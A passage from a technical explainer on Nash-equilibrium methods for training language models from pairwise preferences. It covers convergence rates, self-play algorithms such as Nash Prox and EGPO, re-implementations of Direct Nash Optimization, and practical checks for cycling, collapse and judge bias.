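A developer who trains on comparisons sees both answers and can record a separate win rate for every pair. Each vote then carries information about ε even when the second player is exactly at equilibrium. Hait and colleagues used this to prove the first last-iterate rate of t^(−1/2) for such games. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, sets this beside the earlier rates. With all other factors set to one, the guarantees that hold with high probability compare as follows:

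| What each player sees | Duality gap after t rounds | At t = 10,000 | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, 2023 | t^(−1/8) | 0.32 | 10¹⁶ |
| Own result, 2025 | t^(−1/5) | 0.16 | 10¹⁰ |
| Own result, best possible | t^(−1/4) | 0.10 | 10⁸ |
| Both answers, 2026 | t^(−1/2) | 0.01 | 10⁴ |

Even when the learner sees both answers, Hait and colleagues prove a rate of only t^(−1/4) for the obvious method, which mixes the best current policy with some uniform exploration. Their algorithm works in stages that double in length. At the start of each stage, it estimates the preference matrix from the previous stage's votes and solves a game with a penalty that keeps every answer's probability above zero. It changes the policy only about 13 times in 10,000 rounds, which would suit a system that is expensive to retrain.

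That algorithm's bound also grows with the square of the number of answers, d. Zhang reduces the gap after t comparisons to order √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible dependence on d and t. For 100 answers and a gap of 0.01, the number of comparisons needed falls from 10¹² to 10⁶, again assuming all constants equal one.

Zhang's algorithm shows users answers drawn from an average of a hidden learner's policies, an idea from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025). The average is stable enough to use, but users vote on answers from the averages, and the learner needs win rates against the hidden policies. With exact win rates for every answer, the learner could recover the missing ones by subtracting one average from the next. With single votes, this subtraction would amplify the noise. Zhang instead reweights the votes and slows the learner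 down whenever the hidden policy gives some answer much more often than the average does.

For d possible answers, Zhang's algorithm needs only about d/ε² comparisons, although the matrix has about d²/2 unknowns, because exploitability depends on each answer's win rate against one policy. That is still impossibly many for a language model with 10^500 possible texts. The bound for multiplicative weights grew only with the logarithm of the number of answers, but it assumed exact win rates. Votes on a few texts can be used to estimate preferences among the others only with a model that relates the texts to each other.

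### What general preferences cost

Wu and colleagues give formulas for both models when the set of votes is fixed. To reach an error of ε in the penalised problem, it is enough to have a constant times C · log(N/δ)/ε votes, where C again measures coverage. With τ = 1, the constant is about 120 for Bradley-Terry and about 95,000 for general preferences. With τ = 0.1, it is roughly 8 × 10¹⁰ for Bradley-Terry and 2 × 10³⁹ for general preferences. Most of that gap probably comes from the proof, since the bound of Zhang and colleagues for general preferences grows only like 1/τ³, although it measures coverage differently.

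The number of unknowns gives a more useful estimate of how many comparisons a model needs. A general model removes the error that scores make on cycles, but each extra unknown adds sampling error. In the running example, the best scores are wrong by 0.2 on every pair, so their average squared error is 0.04. A full preference matrix has one more unknown than the scores, which adds about 0.07/m to the average squared error when each pair has m votes. The general model therefore predicts better once each pair has about two votes.

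If each answer in the cycle beats the next only 52% of the time, the scores' average squared error is 0.0004, and the general model needs about 210 votes per pair to do better. With 129 answers and the same average squared error, an unrestricted matrix would need about five million votes in total to be more accurate than the scores. A one-plane vector model would need about 80,000 if one plane can represent the cycles.

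## What survives in the training of language models

Convergence proofs for self-play mostly treat a policy as a table with one adjustable probability per answer. A language model has billions of weights, and changing any of them shifts the probabilities of many texts. The penalised payoff against a fixed opponent has a single peak as a function of the table, but it can have many peaks and flat stretches as a function of the weights, so training can stall far from the best policy.

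Most proofs also assume exact updates, but Zhou and colleagues' analysis of the extragradient method EGPO allows for noisy win rates. The noise leaves a permanent error of up to 4σ² · log(3K) / τ in KL divergence, where σ² measures the noise and K is the number of answers. If the developer estimates each win rate from n votes, σ² is 1/(4n). For three answers and τ = 0.1, the bound is then about 22/n, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,200 votes per answer every time the method needs new win rates.

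The proofs use a fixed, correct preference function, but developers use a learned model that is wrong on some pairs. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, bound the effect of these errors. Their method does not change the language model's weights. It samples N answers to a prompt, has a preference model compare every pair, and draws its reply from the von Neumann winner of the resulting table. With enough samples, the duality gap is at most 3εC, where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and C is one divided by the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any answer.

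In the worst case, any method that relies on the same preference model has a gap of at least εC/(2√2), so none can do much better. With three equally likely answers and an error of five percentage points, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.45, and no method can guarantee a gap below about 0.05. For a 100-token text whose tokens each have probability one half under the reference, C is at least 10³⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful. A correct preference function and full coverage of the answers therefore matter together, since errors do the most damage on answers that the reference rarely produces.

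### Self-play on network weights

The theory closest to practice comes from Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They analyse a method that adjusts the weights directly, called self-play policy gradient:

1. Draw two answers y and y′ from the current policy and ask a judge which is better. Set p to 1 if y wins and to 0 if it loses.
2. Compute the error e = τ · [ log( π(y)/μ(y) ) − log( π(y′)/μ(y′) ) ] − (p − 1/2).
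3. Adjust the weights to lower log π(y) − log π(y′) if e is positive and to raise it if e is negative, in proportion to e.

These steps also perform gradient descent on the online IPO loss, which is the squared difference between the bracket in step 2 and (p − 1/2)/τ. The two methods' gradients differ only by a constant factor and a limit that Tiapkin and colleagues place on extreme errors, so a developer who runs online IPO is already running self-play.

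In the running example with τ = 0.1, each win of A over B sets a target of 5 for the bracket, and each loss sets a target of −5. A wins 70% of the time, so the average target is 2. The average targets for B over C and C over A are 1 and 3. No policy can meet all three, because the bracket's values around a loop must add up to zero. The best compromise sets each answer's log ratio to its average margin against the current policy, divided by τ, plus a constant. A policy that satisfies this condition is the penalised winner.

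Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the penalised winner, with high probability, under these conditions:

- A small change in the weights makes only a small change in the policy. The constant G limits how large the change can be. The loss must also be smooth.
- The gradient is large whenever a rival can do much better than the policy. Its squared length must be at least 2m times the policy's penalised exploitability, apart from a small approximation error. This rules out flat stretches and poor local optima.
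- The gradient estimates have little bias, and the number of comparisons per update grows in proportion to the number of updates so far.
- The penalty is strong enough that τm ≥ G².

The growing batches are unusual, since shrinking steps are enough to average out the noise on a fixed objective. In self-play, a noisy step also changes the opponent, and therefore the best response that the policy has to match.

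With exact gradients, exploitability falls geometrically. With single votes and a table for one prompt, reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε updates and 1/ε² votes, up to logarithmic factors. The more general case, with many prompts and shared weights, takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ votes. If all constants are one and ε is 0.01, the first case needs 10,000 votes and the second needs 100 million.

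A language model meets the easier conditions. Its output layer gives every text a positive probability, and a developer can sample from it and pay for larger batches. The gradient condition is harder to meet. Tiapkin and colleagues verify it for a policy stored as a table and for a class of models in which every change to the weights changes the policy. Their own experiments fall outside that class because they use low-rank adapters, which add the product of two small matrices to each weight matrix. Doubling one small matrix and halving the other changes the weights but not the product or the policy. Training may still converge, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But nobody knows m and G for a language model, so a developer can't check whether the penalty is strong enough.

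### A second anchor

The requirement τm ≥ G² excludes weak penalties, which bring the penalised winner closest to the von Neumann winner. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this requirement by adding a second penalty, of strength τ₂, for moving away from a recent version of the policy. The developer solves the game with both penalties by self-play, replaces the recent version with the solution, and repeats. The penalty for moving away from the original reference stays in place throughout, so the target is still the penalised winner. Magnetic Preference Optimization instead moves its only reference, and its target is the von Neumann winner.

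Each repetition divides the KL divergence from the penalised winner by at least 1 + τ/(2τ₂), apart from the error in solving each game. For τ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 1, this factor is 1.05, so about 47 repetitions are enough for a tenfold reduction. A stronger second anchor makes each game easier to solve but requires more games. The second anchor removes the lower limit on τ, but the conditions on the weights remain.

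Instead of solving each game separately, the practical version, Nash Prox, uses a second anchor whose weights are a moving average of the trained model's weights. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut. In tests with a small neural network on artificial games with cyclic preferences, Nash Prox had lower exploitability, averaged over 25 runs, than online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, whose exploitability went up and down during training.

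### Training in repeated rounds

Developers often train in rounds, each time collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers. Chen and colleagues, who showed how the choice of pairs can reorder the answers in IPO, also study what happens when they repeat IPO in this way. Each round has the exact solution

π_{t+1}(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^α · μ(y)^(1−α) · e^(η · P(y beats ν_t)).

The policy ν_t supplies the answers to compare. A share λ of it comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the reference follows the latest model. The parameter η is one divided by the penalty within a round.

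When all the answers come from the current policy (λ = 1), this is the penalised mirror descent of the earlier sections, with an overall penalty of τ = (1 − α)/η. Fully refreshing the reference (α = 1) removes that penalty and gives multiplicative weights, which circles forever when preferences are cyclic.

For three answers that each beat the next with probability 1/2 + a, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy oscillates around the uniform one without converging if

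α² + a²η²λ²/3 > 1.

More aggressive updates, more on-policy sampling and a more closely refreshed reference all push towards oscillation. For any preferences, they prove convergence if

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖M‖ < 1,

where ‖M‖ is the spectral norm of the table of margins, the most by which multiplying by the table can lengthen a vector. In the running example it is 0.374, so the condition is α + 0.187ηλ < 1.

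This condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose a developer samples only from the current policy and wants the penalised winner for τ = 0.1. With a fixed reference and η = 10, each round multiplies small deviations from the winner by about 1.06, so the policy never converges. With α = 0.9 and η = 1, the target is the same but each round multiplies small deviations by 0.91, and the policy converges. The condition of Chen and colleagues covers neither setting, although the magnetic bound only just covers the second. Refreshing the reference can therefore stabilise training if the developer also takes smaller steps. Using more answers from a fixed source also stabilises training, but changes the target. With λ = 0, the policy becomes a best penalised response to that source.

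If preferences have a strong ranking, the policy can collapse onto a single answer. Chen and colleagues prove that with α = 1 the policy ends up giving only the top answer. With α below 1, the top answer's probability approaches one as ηλ/(1 − α) grows, provided some comparisons come from the fixed source. Suppose there are only two answers, the better one wins 70% of the time, and the reference is uniform. With η = 10 and a fixed reference, the policy ends up giving the better answer 88% of the time. With α = 0.5 it does so 98% of the time, and with α = 0.9 the other answer appears about twice in a billion. Always giving the better answer is the correct solution to the unpenalised game, since that answer is the von Neumann winner. But it does harm when users want variety, or when the preference function is wrong about which answer is better.

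The experiments iterate the formula on small tables and don't train a language model. Chen and colleagues took prompts with four answers from HelpSteer, a data set in which people rate answers on several criteria, and picked a criterion at random for each pair. This produced 118 cyclic tables and 4,924 with a strong ranking. Over 3,000 rounds, larger values of α and ηλ led to stronger oscillation on the cyclic tables and to nearly deterministic policies on the others. Because the tables were built this way, the number of cyclic ones doesn't indicate how often people's preferences are cyclic.

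For one cyclic table, they report lasting oscillation both at α = 0.45 with ηλ = 8 and at α = 0.9 with ηλ = 0.4. The second result doesn't fit the formula, which implies that small deviations at those settings shrink by at least 6% per round for any table of four answers.

### What trained models have shown

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD by training models to summarize Reddit posts. Every run started from the same fine-tuned model. Depending on the run, the opponent was the current policy, the starting model, or a mixture of the two. A larger language model, PaLM 2, then compared every pair of trained models. The model trained against a mixture with 12.5% weight on the starting model beat all the others, including an ordinary RLHF model, which it beat 59.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say that the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show that it is better, since the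 RLHF model learned from a separate reward model.

The run that trained only against the starting model had the lowest win rate against it of all the trained models, at 94.3%, while the RLHF model reached 99.0%. This conflicts with the theory, which predicts that this run should have the highest, apart from the effect of the penalty. This may be because votes carry little information once a policy wins nearly every comparison, whereas an opponent that improves keeps the comparisons close. The results also contain a cycle, but its win rates of 51.1%, 50.1% and 50.1% are far too close to one half to be evidence of a real cycle.

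Zhou and colleagues compared EGPO with five other methods on safety-related prompts, using a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained each method for ten epochs and kept its two best checkpoints. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the best Nash-MD checkpoint, and won between 50.6% and 53.1% of comparisons with Magnetic Preference Optimization (MPO). The judge was the same preference model that had supplied the training signal, so the comparison fairly tests which method optimises that signal best, but not which one people would prefer. The theory requires pairs of answers drawn uniformly from all possible answers, but Zhou and colleagues sampled from the current policy at a high temperature.

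They describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive because one MPO checkpoint beat a Nash-MD checkpoint 53.6% of the time but beat the reference slightly less often than the Nash-MD checkpoint did (71.9% versus 72.8%). The three still have a clear ranking with no cycle, since the MPO checkpoint beats both of the others and the Nash-MD checkpoint beats the reference. The results violate only strong stochastic transitivity, by less than one percentage point. The Bradley-Terry formula fits imperfectly, because it would predict that the MPO checkpoint beats the reference 75.6% of the time.

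The hybrid model HRC, from *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, has separate ranking and cyclic parts. In round t of self-play, its training method multiplies the ranking part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. A language model trained this way, using a preference model built on Gemma-2B, won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 42.1% for ordinary self-play with the vector model GPM and 40.9% with Bradley-Terry. A larger language model, with nine billion parameters, reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval with the HRC method, compared with 48.8% for ordinary self-play with Bradley-Terry.

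The cyclic part contributed little in these runs. Its weight was 0 in the first round, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the ranking part's weight fell from 2 to 1.58. The cyclic part would need 100 rounds to reach a weight of 0.9. The method's convergence guarantee covers only the mixture of all policies, and only in the long run. A useful control would be to multiply an ordinary Bradley-Terry score by 2, 1.71 and 1.58 in the three rounds. If that produced the same gain, the gain would be due to the stronger signal from the ranking part.

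### Direct Nash Optimization, re-implemented

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation of the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, using runs from 2024. For each prompt, the model in training wrote five answers and GPT-4o wrote a sixth, and GPT-4o scored all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. They paired answers that scored at least 5 with answers at least two points lower, or one point lower when the model's own answer beat GPT-4o's. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons under a Bradley-Terry model without a separate reward model. The trained model then became the reference for the next round.

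After three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. The 70B model in the same family scored 41.4%. Mistral 7B, a weaker model, rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its answers grew from about 1,400 to 7,500 characters.

GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, so part of the gain may come from answers that resemble GPT-4o's. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers instead, the 8B model reached 40.1%. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's own answers lowered the result from 43.9% to 37.0%, removing more than half of the gain over the untrained model. Tsai and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so they couldn't measure the variation between runs.

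The procedure also differs greatly from the theory. In the theory, each target is the sigmoid of a difference in win rates, so it can't exceed 0.73, but DPO treats every selected pair as a certain win. The equilibrium guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, which nobody evaluated.

### Did handling cycles cause the gains?

In the training runs of Tsai and colleagues, the preference pairs for a prompt could not form a cycle in any round, because each answer received a single score and every pair ranked a higher-scoring answer above a lower-scoring one. This was true even if direct comparisons by GPT-4o would have produced a cycle. Tsai and colleagues state that they did not test how the method handles intransitive preferences.

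None of the other experiments isolates the effect of cycles either. Munos and colleagues changed the opponent and compared against a separately trained reward model. Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same preference model, so their results concern optimisation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares HRC with Bradley-Terry under the same ordinary self-play. HRC had the higher length-controlled win rate with the smaller preference model but not with the larger one. Its extra outputs could explain that gain just as well as its ability to represent cycles.

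Hosseini and colleagues avoid the training problem by solving a game over 64 sampled answers. According to an outside judge, this raised the expected win rate of an eight-billion-parameter model's summaries from 62.9% to 73.5%, counting a draw as half a win. That roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned with DPO. But the improvement over the base model doesn't by itself show whether solving the game helped, because picking the answer with the best average record also benefits from having 64 to choose from.

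To test directly whether representing cycles matters, a developer would start with prompts where repeated votes have established a cycle among responses, and similar prompts where the responses have a clear ranking. The developer would then train the same language model twice, using preference models that differ only in whether they can represent cycles, and search for the strongest rival to each policy. If it does matter, the policy trained with the preference model that can represent cycles should have an advantage mainly on the cyclic prompts.

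### Checks for a trained policy

Since no theorem covers the whole procedure, a developer has to look for the failures that the theory predicts.

**Comparing every pair of checkpoints can reveal cycling.** Each policy can beat the previous one while training goes round in a circle, so the comparison should include the original reference and some early checkpoints. A sample of 600 votes per pair gives a good chance of telling a 55% win rate from 50%. Six checkpoints make 15 pairs, so comparing them all takes 9,000 votes. If the final checkpoint beats its predecessor but clearly loses to an older one, the policy is probably cycling. The developer should also break the results down by type of prompt, because if the checkpoints form a cycle in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the rest, every overall win rate can be 50%.

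**Training a rival.** The developer freezes the final policy and trains a copy of the reference model to beat it, using the training judge. On new prompts, the amount by which the rival's win rate exceeds one half is a lower bound on exploitability. Failure to find a strong rival proves little, since the search may have been poor. But a strong rival can show that training has not reached the penalised winner. Against the penalised winner, a rival's win rate can exceed one half by at most τ times the rival's extra divergence from the reference. Suppose τ is 0.01, the final policy has a divergence of 5 from the reference, and the rival has a divergence of 12. If the final policy is the penalised winner, the rival can win at most 57% of the time. If the rival wins 60%, and sampling error can't explain the excess over 57%, the final policy is not the penalised winner.

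**It is worth tracking the policy's drift from the original reference.** The penalised winner's divergence from the reference is at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1. If the policy exceeds this, it has overshot its target or the developer has weakened the penalty by refreshing the reference. Divergence that repeatedly rises and falls suggests circling, while a steady rise with increasingly uniform answers suggests collapse. Average answer length is also worth recording, since Mistral's answers became more than five times as long in three rounds.

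**Evaluation should use a judge that played no part in training.** Tsai and colleagues cite a study that measured the advantage a judge gives to models trained on data from a related model. The study's score for this advantage averaged about 24% when the judge had generated the data itself, and 3% to 9% when the judge and the model that generated the data were only from the same family. Hosseini and colleagues asked their outside judge about each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdicts agreed. The outside judge should also assess the trained rival. If the rival wins only according to the training judge, the win probably reflects an error in the preference model rather than a weakness that users would notice.

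### Reading a win-rate table

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Gemma model with three methods, using a small Gemma preference model to supply the votes. A larger Gemma model, which had played no part in training, then compared the results on new prompts. Each entry is the row's win rate against the column:

| | Starting model | Online IPO | Online DPO | Nash Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
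| Online IPO | 93.6% | – | 47.2% | 43.7% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | 52.8% | – | 46.6% |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 56.3% | 53.4% | – |

The table has a clear ranking, with no cycle. Nash Prox beats online DPO and online IPO, online DPO beats online IPO, and all three beat the starting model. The 99.9% intervals for the three close contests extend 1.7 points to either side, and none includes 50%.

If one score per model is enough, as Bradley-Terry assumes, the odds from two comparisons should multiply to give the odds for the third. The odds are about 1.12 for online DPO over online IPO and 1.15 for Nash Prox over online DPO. Their product, 1.29, predicts that Nash Prox beats online IPO 56.2% of the time, and the actual figure is 56.3%.

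In the first column, online IPO does slightly better than online DPO against the starting model, although it loses to online DPO directly. The difference in this column is only 0.4 points, and the intervals extend about 1.1 points each way, so it may be noise. Win rates against a weak opponent also compress differences. Nash Prox and online IPO are less than one point apart in this column, but more than 12 points apart when compared directly.

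Among these four models, Nash Prox is the von Neumann winner, with an exploitability of zero, but a model trained specifically against it might still beat it. The table averages over prompts, so it can't rule out cycles among the answers to a single prompt.

Nash Prox and online IPO both aim for a penalised winner, so the gap between them is evidence that the second anchor helps, rather than that handling cycles does. Online DPO beat online IPO even though only online DPO assumes a Bradley-Terry model. If cycles had mattered much in this training data, the opposite result would have been more likely.
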